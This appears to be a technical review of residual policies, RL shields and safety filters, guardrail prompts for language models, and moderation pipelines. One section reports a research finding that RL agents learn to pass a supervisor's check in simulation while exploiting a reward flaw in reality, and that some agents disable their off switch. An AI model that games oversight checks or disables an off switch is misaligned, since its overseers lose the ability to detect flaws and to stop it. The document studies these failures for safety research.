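Kim and colleagues used the open model GR00T-N1.5 as the base for five tabletop tasks. Their residual policy receives the positions of the relevant objects, the robot's state and the base's action, but no images. They trained it entirely in simulation, with a second copy of the base that had learned from simulated replays of the same demonstrations. On the real robot, the number of successes rose from 42 to 76 in 100 trials. It rose from 14 to 20 in 20 trials for closing a drawer, but only from 5 to 8 in 20 for standing a cup upright.

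The residual's success depended heavily on its inputs. A residual that worked from images succeeded in 47 of 100 trials, barely more than the base controller. One that first learned from exact simulator data and then learned to imitate its own behaviour from images succeeded in 46. This second residual succeeded in only 4 of 20 trials at picking up and placing a block, while the base controller alone succeeded in 9. A residual can therefore make the robot perform worse when its inputs differ from those it was trained on.

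Kim and colleagues prepared their residual for one such difference. In a tenth of the training steps, they replaced the objects' positions with zeros, so the residual learned to act without them. On the real robot, the system also sets the positions to zero whenever the tracking software reports low confidence, so the residual can still act without relying on positions that are probably wrong. Without this preparation, success was 58 in 100.

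*VLaRL* (2026) takes the opposite approach to images by giving its residual the pretrained model's internal representation of the scene. Another small network makes the simulated representations resemble the real ones. After training in simulation, the residual improved real-world success on all four tasks tested, with each of two base models.

### Terrain and faults that were not in training

A residual can also correct a *model-predictive controller*, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead using a physical model of the robot. In *Residual MPC*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a residual for the legs of a 25 kg humanoid and multiplied its torques by 0.1 before adding them to the controller's. In simulation, the range of forward and backward speeds the robot could follow grew by about 78%. The robot also stopped knocking its knees together in fast turns. The controller's plans did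 not account for these collisions.

For comparison, they trained a policy from scratch with the same rewards. It learned to glide across the floor by rapidly vibrating its ankles, which exploited a flaw in the simulator. The residual policy took proper steps at the controller's rhythm. As with the vent lid, the base controller preserved a way of doing the task that the reward alone did not ensure.

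Jeon and colleagues trained the humanoid's residual policy only on flat ground. In simulation, the combined policy crossed rough and stepped terrain on which the controller alone soon fell. It also coped with new gaits and a swing height doubled after training to help the feet clear higher steps. To avoid damaging the physical robot, they tested it only on ordinary walking and turning.

Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues (2026), in *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery*, did not train the residual until a fault occurred. They added faults such as weakened motors to simulated walking robots, and the residual learned while the robot moved, by comparing the robot's joints with a recording of normal walking. With weakened motors, a humanoid's average score rose from 8,168 to 13,981, although scores varied by roughly 5,000 between runs. Results also improved when the fault was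 stiffer joints or higher friction.

### How large is the residual where the base already works?

The most direct test would run the base controller alone from each starting position, then compare the size of the residual from positions where the base succeeds and from those where it fails. None of these experiments reports that comparison, though a few measure something close to it.

Jayasinghe and colleagues tracked the size of the residual before, during and after a motor fault. It was near zero before the fault, rose while the robot performed badly, and fell quickly once they removed the fault. This pattern came from a gate, which multiplies the residual by a factor that stays near zero until the robot's average reward has been below normal for some time. So the measurement shows that the gate worked, not that the residual policy had learned to output zero. The gate needs a running score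 of the robot's performance, and it responds to sustained decline rather than single mistakes.

In the humanoid experiment, Jeon and colleagues divided the size of the residual's torques by the size of the controller's. The ratio was higher at faster forward speeds and in turns where the knees were likely to collide, so the residual did more where the controller was weak. But it altered the controller's torques throughout each step, and just before a foot touched the ground, its torques almost directly opposed the controller's.

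This opposition is a problem for another safeguard that Jayasinghe and colleagues use, which blocks any correction that points against the base's action overall. The safeguard improved recovery from many of the faults they tested, but on the humanoid it would have blocked much of what the residual did around foot contact. It could also have blocked the repair in the slippery-block task, where the controller pushes too hard and the correction has to oppose that push.

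Kim and colleagues report that their residual contributes less when the base is already moving towards the goal, and call this selective correction. Across all five tasks, they measure the contribution by the cosine of the angle between the residual and the direction of the goal, which doesn't depend on the residual's size. A residual with a low value isn't pointing at the goal, but it could still be large.

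*Dejavu* (2025), which adds a residual to a frozen vision-language-action model, states that the residual "naturally shrinks towards zero" when the system is uncertain. To support using a residual, it reports that a version predicting whole actions succeeded less often and took more steps. This doesn't show that the residual is small where the base model already succeeds, because a residual can perform better without being small there.

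## What does an agent learn while a shield corrects its actions?

An agent trained behind a shield learns to do well with the shield in place but often doesn't learn which actions the shield is blocking. Because the shield can replace an unsafe action, the agent sometimes chooses one action and sees the results of another. What it learns then depends on which action the training algorithm credits with those results. Gaps in its learning may be harmless while the shield is on, but they can matter a great deal once it is removed.

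### Building a shield

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) build a shield from a *safety specification*, which defines what must never happen, and a coarse model of the environment, which describes what can follow each action. Neither has to include the reward.

Their example is a hot water tank that holds up to 100 litres. Every second, a controller opens or closes the inflow valve. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and the outflow is between 0 and 1. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting has to last at least three seconds to limit wear. The specification is in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. One line of it reads

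G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close),

where G means "always" and X means "one step later". If the valve is open now and closed a second later, it must also stay closed for the two seconds after that.

The construction then treats control as a game between the system and its environment. In each turn, the environment produces any observation that the model allows, and the system picks an action. The system loses if it reaches an unsafe state. To solve the game, a program starts with all the safe states and removes those from which the environment can force the system out of the set. It repeats this until no more states can be removed. The remaining states form the *winning region*, and the shield permits an action only if the next state is certain to be in that region.

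For the tank, the game has 602 states, and the resulting shield prevents the valve from being opened when the level is above 93 litres. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, letting in 2 litres per second. With no outflow, opening it at 94 litres would raise the level to 100, whereas from 93 litres the level can reach only 99. The shield also opens the valve when the level is too low and keeps it open until the tank holds 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed could drain 3 litres.

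Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield interferes as little as the model allows. It blocks an action only if some environment that fits the model could then cause a violation that no later choice could rule out. The actual environment may be milder, though. If the inflow never exceeded 1.2 litres per second, opening the valve at 94 litres would be harmless, but the shield would still block it. A coarser model leads to more needless blocks. If the environment does something the model excludes, the guarantee no longer holds.

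### Two placements, and which action gets the credit

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places for the shield. A shield in front of the agent gives it a list of safe actions at every step, and the agent picks one. A shield behind the agent checks the agent's chosen action and replaces it with a safe one if it is unsafe. A shield behind the agent also works with a policy that has finished training, and the agent needs no information about the shield.

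Alshiekh and colleagues give two ways to score an action that the agent proposed but the shield replaced. The training algorithm can penalize the proposal, so the agent learns that it was a bad choice without carrying it out. Or the algorithm can give the proposal the reward that the substitute earned. The agent then has no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions, because the shield replaces each of them with a safe one. They conclude that the shield has to stay on after training in both cases, since even an agent trained with penalties may still propose some unsafe actions.

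Penalties can also make the agent worse at its task. In one experiment, a simulated robot had to visit two areas of a grid while another robot circled the centre. Some agents submitted one action at each step, while others ranked three and the shield carried out the first safe one. Only an agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the best route. The other shielded agents settled on worse routes. In a driving simulation, an agent without a shield was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded agent never crashed and learned faster.

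### Ignoring the correction, steering around it or adapting to it

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, worked out what several standard algorithms learn when something such as a shield, a human supervisor or a damaged motor changes their actions before execution. The analysis assumes that the algorithm is told which action was executed and credits the reward to that action.

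The algorithms differ in how they estimate the value of what comes next. Q-learning and Sarsa both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward after taking action a in state s. After each step, they move this estimate towards a target, where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state and γ is a discount on later rewards:

- Q-learning: r + γ·(the highest Q(s′, a) for any action a)
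- Virtual Sarsa: r + γ·Q(s′, the action that the policy proposes in s′)
- Empirical Sarsa: r + γ·Q(s′, the action actually executed in s′)

The targets for Q-learning and virtual Sarsa do not depend on the modification. Langlois and Everitt prove that both algorithms converge to the policy that would be best if nothing ever modified the agent's actions, provided that training continues to include every action in every state. The policy learned by empirical Sarsa reflects modifications in later states but not in the present one. With methods that search directly for the policy with the highest total reward, such as evolution strategies, the learned policy reflects both.

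Their own small test environment separates these cases. An agent first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it ends up in the other place. It can then complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. In simulation, completing earns 0 and exploiting earns 1. In reality, completing earns 2 and exploiting earns 3. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor checks what the agent's policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the task and gives the agent a penalty of 3.

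Q-learning ranks the options by their unmodified rewards. Exploiting the flaw in reality earns a reward of 3, so the agent chooses reality and tries to exploit it in both places. The supervisor stops the agent whenever it reaches reality. The agent's average reward is 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1 = −2.6.

An agent trained with Empirical Sarsa also prefers exploiting to completing in both places, because it values exploiting at 3 and completing at 2 in reality, and at 1 and 0 in simulation. But it estimates the value of going to reality from the executed action, which is the abort. Reality is therefore worth −3 and simulation 1, so the agent chooses simulation, where no one intervenes. It earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.6.

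Evolution strategies compare whole policies by the reward they receive. The highest-scoring policy completes the task as intended in simulation, passes the check, and exploits the flaw in reality, for an average reward of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7. A policy that completed the task as intended in both settings would receive 1.8.

| Method | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
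|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |
| Honest agent, for comparison | Reality | Complete | Complete | 1.8 |

Langlois and Everitt trained each method 100 times, and every run ended with the policy shown. The agent with the highest reward learned to fool the check. Langlois and Everitt regard Q-learning and virtual Sarsa as arguably the most desirable here despite their low reward, because these agents exploit the flaw openly and so reveal it to the supervisor.

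However, ignoring modifications isn't always desirable. In another of their tests, an agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions would be random. Q-learning drank the whisky because it didn't account for the effect on its later actions. The same algorithm left its off switch alone in a test where disabling the switch would have prevented interruptions. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch.

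What the agent learns also depends on which action the algorithm credits with the reward. If it credits the proposed action, any change to that action becomes part of the environment, just as a base controller does for a residual, and Q-learning learns to take the change into account. Langlois and Everitt point out that this would have kept Q-learning away from the whisky. A designer can therefore choose whether the agent adapts to a shield, at least when the shield responds only to the action proposed in the current state. The supervisor in the simulation test doesn't meet that condition, because it inspects what the policy would do in other states.

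The convergence proof for Q-learning doesn't quite cover a strict shield. The proof requires the agent to execute every action in every state repeatedly, and a shield that always blocks an action prevents this. If the algorithm updates only executed actions, its estimate for the blocked action comes from the initial settings or, in a neural network, from similar actions elsewhere. The agent may then rate an unsafe action highly because it has no evidence against it.

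### Taking the shield away in Snake

In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) removed the shield from shielded agents to measure what they had learned. The agents played a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which a player wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first or by cutting off the other snake so that it crashes.

While the snake moves along a corridor, the shield's program models the possible moves of both snakes and computes the risk of a collision for each direction at the next crossing. The shield blocks directions whose risk is above a threshold, but always leaves at least one open. Computing this during play avoids analysing every possible position in advance. In the first experiment the program modelled 15 steps ahead, and computations for up to 17 steps always took less than a second.

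The main experiment trained agents using deep Q-learning, which estimates Q with a neural network, and rewards that encouraged reckless play. An agent got 10 points for an apple and 100 for a win, and lost 100 for a defeat and 50 for a tie. One agent trained without a shield and another with a shield that blocked any move with more than a 1% risk. Two more trained with what Könighofer and colleagues call an *informed* shield, which also deducts 100 points for every blocked action. One of these shields used the 1% threshold and the other used 50%. After training, each agent played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the 1% shield.

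| Training | Wins in 1,000 games without a shield | Wins in 1,000 games with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, 1% threshold | 698 | 906 |
| Shield, 1% threshold, with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Shield, 50% threshold, with penalties | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, how the agents had trained made little difference. A gap of 19 wins in 1,000 games could easily arise by luck between two equally good agents. With the shield off, the agent that had trained without one was clearly the best. It had learned from its own collisions, while the agent trained behind the strict shield had hardly had any. The penalties helped, but even the better of the two penalised agents won 94 fewer games than the agent trained without a shield.

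Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalties come too early to teach the agent what the danger is. The shield penalises a move that could lead to a collision several steps later, whereas an unprotected agent loses points when it collides. The size of the penalty may also be a problem. The agent loses 100 points, the same as for losing the game, whether a move has a 2% risk of collision or is almost certain to end in a crash.

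All three shielded agents also learned a different style of play, concentrating on cutting off the other snake instead of eating apples and keeping their distance. This strategy is sensible for a snake that can't crash but dangerous without protection. The shield therefore influenced more than the moves it blocked, because it made approaching the opponent worthwhile. This resembles spread, although here a fixed mechanism changed the learned behaviour around its own interventions.

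Training without a shield sometimes left an agent less prepared to play with one. In an earlier experiment, Könighofer and colleagues tested much simpler Q-learning agents with the shield on. The agent that had trained with the shield won 96 of 100 games, and the one that had trained without it won 54.

### Agents that kept their advantage

Removing the shield did much less harm in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022). The paper used six grid tasks, such as crossing a maze of traps or reaching an exit ahead of a faster robot, in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings. The shield tracks every position the agent could be in, given what it has seen and done, and permits only actions that are safe from all of them.

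Carr and colleagues trained one group of agents with the shield throughout and another without it. For a third group, they switched the shield off after 1,000 of the 5,000 training episodes. For a fourth, they phased it out from that point by gradually lowering the probability of applying it from 1 to 0. The table shows how many of the 5,000 episodes had a safety violation, averaged over the six tasks.

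| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out | 27 | 5 |

Agents that started with a shield also earned more reward after its removal than agents that never had one. Those whose shield was removed gradually earned about as much as agents that kept it. The count of 27 violations during learning is partly due to the shield still being active some of the time, so the 5 violations afterwards are better evidence of what the agents learned. Sudden removal led to half as many violations as training without a shield, but that was still far too many for a task where safety matters.

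The results differ from those in Snake partly because Carr and colleagues kept training the agents after removing the shield. Once an agent's unsafe actions had consequences, it could correct its estimates, and removing the shield gradually let it do so a few mistakes at a time. The Snake agents had the shield throughout training and lost it only for the test, so they could not make these corrections.

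The other main difference is how much an agent could learn without a shield. In Snake, it collected apples often and lost points whenever it crashed, but in the grid tasks, rewards were rare. When it had to evade the faster robot, a random agent reached the exit about 1% of the time without a shield and 8% of the time with one. In the maze, a random agent without a shield crashed after about 12 steps on average, while a shielded one reached the exit after about 47. In a task with patrolling robots, the agent without a shield learned to stay in a corner where no robot could reach it, and its average reward was −100, compared with a best possible average of 991.

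The shield therefore gave agents in the grid tasks their first experience of success, and they could keep what they had learned after the shield was removed. Their advantage was largely over agents that had never learned the task. In Snake, the unshielded agent had learned the task well, and the shielded agents did worse because they lacked experience with collisions. A shield seems most useful as temporary help when success is rare and the agent can keep learning after the shield is removed.

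### No cost in the long run if the filter stays

If the shield stays on permanently, the agent's ignorance of blocked actions needn't reduce its performance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves this for an ideal *safety filter*, the usual name for a shield placed after the agent in systems with continuous states and actions.

The definition of a *perfect* filter starts from the largest set of states in which some policy can keep the system safe forever. An action is safe if it is certain to keep the system in this set. A perfect filter leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe action with a safe one. If φ(s, a) is the action the filter executes when the agent proposes a in state s, then the agent learns in an environment where proposing a has the effects and reward of φ(s, a).

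The best reward an agent can earn behind the filter equals that of the best safe policy. It is at least as high because the filter doesn't change a policy that proposes only safe actions, so the best safe policy earns the same reward with or without it. It can't be higher because the executed actions form a safe policy whatever the agent proposes. So if training gets within ε of the best possible reward in the filtered environment, the filtered policy's reward in the real environment is also within ε of the best safe policy's.

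The theorem requires every episode to start in the safe set, the environment and the filter to stay the same over time, rewards to be bounded, and the filter to be perfect. An overcautious filter would block some safe actions, and the agent could do no better than the best policy the filter allows. Könighofer and colleagues saw this in a Snake experiment with a more cautious agent. Training rewards were slightly lower with a 1% shield threshold than with a 50% one. The 1% shield kept the snake away from apples whenever there was a slight risk, so the opponent could finish first.

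Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car that had to reach a goal between pillars or drive fast around a circle inside a square wall. They couldn't build an exact filter, so they trained neural networks to approximate one. One version simulated the car's future before each action and checked that the car could still stop safely. This version had no violations in five training runs per task, and its final rewards matched or exceeded those of two common methods without a filter. Another version needed less computation because it relied only on the network's output. It allowed some violations, but fewer than the unfiltered methods did. These results support the theorem for systems that keep their filter, but they don't show what the car would do without one. The proof also sets no limit on how many unsafe actions the learned policy proposes.

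Adding a filter only after training can cause problems. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) flew a small drone along a path that would have taken it outside its permitted area. A controller trained without the filter tracked the path badly when the filter was added. Such a controller can keep pushing against a limit while the filter pushes back, which makes the motion jerky. A controller trained with the filter, and with a penalty for each correction, flew more smoothly and accurately. The researchers warn that the agent may come to depend on the filter, but they accept this risk because their drone always flies with it.

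### Many proposals, one executed action

Oh and colleagues' theorem describes the best policy, but training may have difficulty finding it. A common kind of filter replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, so all the unsafe actions that lie in the same direction from a point on the edge of the safe set become the same action. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

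Suppose an action is a single number u, the filter caps it at 0.3, and the reward is 1 − (u + 0.5)², which is highest at u = −0.5. If the agent proposes 0.9, the filter executes 0.3 and the reward is 0.36. Proposing 0.8 or 0.4 gives the same result. The agent should propose a much lower number, but a small step down from 0.9 doesn't improve the reward. Unless it happens to try something below 0.3, it can't tell which way to move.

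When actions have several dimensions, the agent loses only part of this information. It can still learn how to move along the edge of the safe set, but not how far outside the set its proposed action lies.

Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways of training with such a filter. The first treats the filter as part of the environment, so the critic, the network that estimates future reward, has to learn the filter's effects from data. An accurate critic gives the same value to all proposals that lead to the same executed action, so its slope across those proposals is zero and provides no signal for changing the policy. The second treats the filter as the last layer of the policy and computes the gradient through it. That gradient is zero in the same directions, however accurate the critic is.

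They prove that the best achievable reward is the same whether the filter is in the environment or inside the policy, which agrees with Oh and colleagues' result. For one family of algorithms, whose policies choose actions at random and whose critics evaluate only states, even the training updates are identical. The two arrangements differ for policies that always choose the same action in a given state. In tests on four control tasks, placing the filter in the environment was often better, and several runs with the filter inside the policy failed to converge. An imperfect critic can help here, because its errors may leave some slope where an accurate critic would be flat.

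The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction:

penalty = w·(proposed action − executed action)².

In the example above with w = 1, a proposal of 0.9 incurs a penalty of 0.36 and one of 0.8 incurs 0.25. This brings their total rewards to 0 and 0.11, so the agent earns more by lowering its proposal. Once its proposals fall below 0.3, the penalty is zero and the ordinary reward leads it to −0.5. A fixed penalty for every correction, like the one in Snake, would be the same for 0.9 and 0.8.

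When the filter is inside the policy, the penalty can be added directly to the training loss. In Markgraf and colleagues' illustration, this moved the policy only to the edge of the safe set, so they trained a second critic to estimate future penalties, which moved the policy into the interior. The loss penalty and the second critic each improved the results on all four tasks. With the better of the two, a filter inside the policy performed as well as or better than a penalised filter in the environment, but took 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

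Penalties didn't always help. Large values of w sharply reduced performance on one balancing task. In a navigation task where the shortest route runs close to obstacles, every remedy made the algorithm with random policies slightly worse. A penalty on corrections pushes the agent away from the limit, but the best safe actions in this task were near it.

Aliasing also helps explain why removing a filter is risky. With the filter on, proposals of 0.4 and 0.9 earn the same reward, so the agent could learn to make either one. Without the filter, one breaks the limit slightly and the other by a wide margin. Penalizing corrections favors the smaller violation, though Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues caution that a penalty can't guarantee safe proposals.

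### Using the corrections as lessons

A system can also use the filter as a teacher and then run without it. Cao and Borrelli (2026) note in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* that ordinary shielded training guarantees the safety of the filtered actions but not of the policy by itself.

One method trains a network to imitate demonstrations, some of which may be unsafe. After each ordinary training step, it takes several safety steps. In these, a safety filter computes the safe action closest to each action the network outputs, and the network trains to output that safe action instead. A shielded agent, by contrast, usually sees only what happened after the correction.

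In a simulated car race without a filter, the share of episodes with a violation fell from 15% for plain imitation to 1% for Cao and Borrelli's method, and lap times were equally good. Adding a penalty for violations to the imitation loss led to about six times as many violating episodes as their method, even with the best penalty weight. Cao and Borrelli also prove that, under certain conditions, the network's actions on its training states approach the safe set. The racing task didn't meet those conditions, and they attribute the improvement there to the data the method collected during training. A valid filter would have prevented the remaining violations.

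### Removing a guardrail from a language model

Developers of language models can use a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model reads before the user's request, as temporary protection during training. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, trained a small open model, VibeThinker-3B, under a *guardrail* prompt that told it to assess each request, refuse harmful ones and help with the rest. They then tested the model without a guardrail.

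The researchers had two reasons for this design. Without the guardrail, a model may answer some harmful requests unsafely every time, so training has no safe answer to reward. Also, people who download an open model may not use any guardrail, so its safety without one matters most.

A guardrail of this kind changes what the model reads, whereas a shield changes the action after the agent has chosen it. With the guardrail, the model still writes the refusal itself, so training rewards the text it actually produced and there's no doubt about which action deserves the credit. However, the model could still learn to refuse only when the instruction is present.

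Latif and colleagues' method, ESPG, is an evolution strategy, the family of methods that adapted fully to the supervisor in Langlois and Everitt's test. In each round, it creates 30 slightly altered copies of the model and scores their answers with the help of another language model. It then moves the weights towards the better copies while pulling them back towards the original model. The training set had only 15 harmful and 15 harmless requests.

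The test used 200 other harmful requests, with eight answers to each. Without the guardrail, the share of unsafe answers fell from 15.4% for the original model to 9.9% after ESPG. The same method without the pull towards the original weights gave 13.8%, which was not clearly different from the original model's share. GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, gave 15.2%. On 200 mathematics problems, accuracy was 93.0% for the original model, 92.5% after ESPG and 88.0% after GRPO.

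All three versions had trained with the same guardrail, but only ESPG produced a clear improvement that lasted without it. Evidently, the guardrail alone doesn't determine whether an improvement lasts after it is removed. The comparison with GRPO is loose because that run used 1,000 training requests and a different number of answers per request. Each method also had only one training run, and the same language model judged the answers in training and in the test.

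Latif and colleagues say that their experiment does not isolate the effect of removing the guardrail. They checked the models during training with the guardrail on, but used different requests and settings for generating answers. The 9.9% therefore shows that some of the improvement was present without the guardrail, but not how much was lost by removing it. Measuring that loss directly would require giving the same trained model the same requests with and without the guardrail instruction, as Könighofer and colleagues did with the shield in Snake.

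## How do content moderation systems split work between rules and models?

A typical moderation system first applies fixed rules, which take little compute, then gives a model the posts that the rules don't act on. People handle reports, doubtful cases and appeals. This order saves work, but it also determines which posts the model can learn from, much as a shield determines which actions an agent experiences. A model trained only on posts that pass a word list may have learned almost nothing about the posts that the list removes, which matters mainly when someone changes the list.

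### From upload to appeal

Platforms detect violations with a mix of fixed rules, learned models and human moderators, as Singhal, Ling and colleagues found in *SoK* (2022), a comparison of fourteen of them. The order varies, but a post with a picture might go through these steps:

1. The platform computes a *perceptual hash* of the picture, a fingerprint of its visible features, and compares it with the fingerprints of banned pictures. Facebook, Google, Twitter and Microsoft founded a group that shares a database of such fingerprints for terrorist material.
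2. Keyword rules search the text. On the chat service Discord, a rule can match whole words only or also parts of words, and it can have a list of exceptions. Whole-word matching would have stopped AutoModerator from removing "entrenched" because it contains "tren".
3. A classifier or a language model scores what remains.
4. Readers report posts that the earlier steps missed.
5. Human moderators review the reports and the model's doubtful cases. They can remove a post, or leave it up with a warning label or a smaller audience.
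6. The author can appeal. Under European data protection law, a person has to review an automated decision that someone challenges.

The model's task in step 3 depends on where its posts come from. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (Son, Baek and colleagues, 2022) describes two arrangements, and in both, people review the posts the model leaves undecided. Many of the posts that users report are harmful, so the model removes the clear violations. New posts are far more numerous and mostly harmless, so the model approves the plainly harmless ones.

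*Crossmod* (2019) gave Reddit's volunteer moderators a learned system to use alongside AutoModerator's keyword rules. After interviewing 11 moderators from 10 communities, its developers trained a group of classifiers on moderators' past decisions in many communities, then tested the system on simulated live conversations from two very large communities. In August 2026, Reddit expanded its test of Rules Hub, in which a language model checks whether a post breaks the intent of a community's rule. According to a Reddit statement quoted by Social Media Today, moderators choose which rules it enforces and whether it queues, filters or removes matching posts. Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026) reports that moderators can also try a rule on older posts before switching it on.

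Bluesky, a social network whose posts and moderation labels are public, divides the work by type of violation. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) describes the network's nine main labels, citing the company's transparency report. An outside service called Hive automatically assigns the six that cover sexual content, graphic images and self-harm, and human moderators assign the three for rudeness, intolerance and threats. The division makes sense because nudity is usually clear from the picture alone, while whether a remark is rude can depend on the conversation.

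### What the rules keep out of the training data

Readers can't report a post that a rule removed before they saw it. Its author might appeal, but only if the platform announces the removal and the author thinks an appeal is worth the trouble. The log therefore contains a lot of evidence about posts the rules left up and very little about posts they removed.

If the owner leaves the removed posts out of the training data, the model gets no examples that contain the listed words, so the data doesn't determine how it treats them. An exemption in the rules can make this worse. Suppose a forum's list of insults applies only to accounts less than a month old. The posts with listed insults that stay up all come from established members, who mostly use them in jokes and quotations. A model trained on these posts can learn that an insult is a sign of a harmless post.

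The owner could instead count every removal as a violation, but the model then learns to copy the rules, including their mistakes. In *Decoding the Rule Book*, Kim, Beniwal and colleagues extracted tables of scored words and phrases from Reddit communities' past removals and found that these tables performed about as well as neural moderation models. This doesn't prove that the neural models had learned a word list. But if a word list made many of the removals, training on them does little to teach a model anything else, and the model's agreement with the rules isn't independent evidence that the rules are right.

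A better solution is to pay reviewers for the missing labels. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, warns that a deployed model can influence which data it is later trained on. It suggests adding some randomness or shielding some data from the model's influence. With rules, reviewers can judge a random sample of removed posts without publishing any of them. If the rules remove 20,000 posts and are right about 90% of them, a sample of 200 would contain about 20 mistakes, enough to estimate the error rate at between roughly 6% and 14%. Training a model takes a larger sample, which would also include the correct removals that a log of failures lacks.

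Labels can also be missing for posts that stay up. Majumdar and colleagues collected the 1,000 unlabeled Bluesky posts that most resembled a sample of labeled ones, and judged that 34.6% violated the policy. Anyone who trained a model on Bluesky's labels and treated unlabeled posts as harmless would mislabel about a third of these posts, which are closest to the boundary the model has to learn.

### Why precision falls on what remains

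Rules-first filtering can make a classifier look worse even when its error rates don't change. Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 posts, of which 30,000 violate its policy. Its rules remove 20,000 posts, of which 18,000 violate the policy. Its classifier flags 80% of violating posts (its *recall*) and 1% of harmless ones. *Precision* is the share of flagged posts that violate the policy.

| | All posts | Posts the rules leave up |
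|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000,000 | 980,000 |
| Violating | 30,000 | 12,000 |
| Violating and flagged (80%) | 24,000 | 9,600 |
| Harmless and flagged (1%) | 9,700 | 9,680 |
| Precision | 71% | 50% |

The rules take away 60% of the violating posts but only 0.2% of the harmless ones. The classifier's correct flags therefore fall by 60%, while its false alarms hardly change. In general,

odds that a flagged post violates = (recall / false-positive rate) × odds that any post violates.

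The first factor is 80 in both columns. The odds that any post violates are 3 to 97 before the rules act and 12 to 968 afterwards. The odds that a flagged post violates therefore fall from about 2.5 to about 1. To get back to 71% precision, the classifier's false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.4%.

Together, the rules and the classifier remove 92% of violating posts with a precision of 70%, compared with 80% and 71% for the classifier alone. So even if a reviewer finds that half of the classifier's flags are wrong, that doesn't mean the classifier has broken or that putting the rules first was a mistake.

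The real outcome is probably less favorable, because rules tend to catch the obvious violations, which are also the easiest for a classifier to catch. Suppose the classifier's recall is 95% on the violations that the rules catch. For its overall recall to be 80%, its recall on the other violations must be 57.5%, and its precision on the remaining posts drops to 42%. Compared with the classifier alone, the combined system then removes 900 more violating posts, for a total of 24,900, and wrongly removes 1,980 more harmless ones. In that case, the rules add little except speed, low cost and decisions that people can easily check.

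### Removing more posts, restoring them, or both

The classifier in this example can only add removals, so it can correct the rules' 12,000 misses but not their 2,000 wrongful removals. Its negative flips are all harmless posts that the rules had left up. The strictest-verdict design that Handschuh and colleagues tested on invoices has the same limits. A model that can only restore posts, like the one the forum owner first wanted, can correct wrongful removals but not misses, and its negative flips are abusive posts that return to the site.

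The next table applies the same classifier, with the same error rates on every kind of post, in each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Violating posts removed (of 30,000) | Harmless posts removed (of 970,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 18,000 | 2,000 |
| Classifier alone | 24,000 | 9,700 |
| Classifier may only remove more | 27,600 | 11,680 |
| Classifier may only restore | 14,400 | 20 |
| Classifier may do both | 24,000 | 9,700 |

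The restoring classifier returns 1,980 harmless posts to the site, but also 3,600 violating ones, because it misses 20% of violations. Its threshold suits finding violations, but a model that overturns removals should restore a post only when it is very confident that the post is harmless. If the classifier can both remove and restore posts at the same threshold, the rules have no effect. For the rules to affect the outcome, the owner has to require stronger evidence for overturning them than for deciding a new case.

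The table's figure of 20 wrongful removals is too low, because the harmless posts that a word list removes contain insults, which are likely to mislead a classifier too. If the classifier blocked these posts as often as Twitch's learned chat filter did at its worst, 89.5% of the time, it would restore only 210 of the 2,000 wrongly removed posts.

Negative flips in which the model restores an abusive post are also easier for the owner to discover than those in which it removes a harmless one, because readers can report the restored post. Readers can't see a removed post, so usually only its author can object.

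### Rules for when to trust the model

People can also write the rules that decide when a classifier acts. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022), people chose keywords to identify the kinds of comment on which a toxicity classifier was trustworthy. The system reported a comment only if it contained one of these keywords and the classifier predicted that it was toxic. A keyword can work well in such a rule even if it would be absurd as a filter by itself. "You" was one of the most productive keywords for Wikipedia comments, because the classifier was good at distinguishing personal attacks from other uses of the word.

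Lai and colleagues trained the classifier on 70,000 Wikipedia comments and recruited 240 crowdworkers. Half wrote rules for other Wikipedia comments and half for comments from Reddit, which the classifier had not been trained on. Within each half, a quarter worked without the classifier and wrote ordinary keyword rules, which report every comment that contains the word. The others could search for a word and see the classifier's predictions, and some also received explanations of them. None of them learned which predictions were correct. Each participant wrote at least ten rules. Their bonus rose by 10 cents for every 100 toxic comments the rules reported and fell by 10 cents for every 100 harmless ones.

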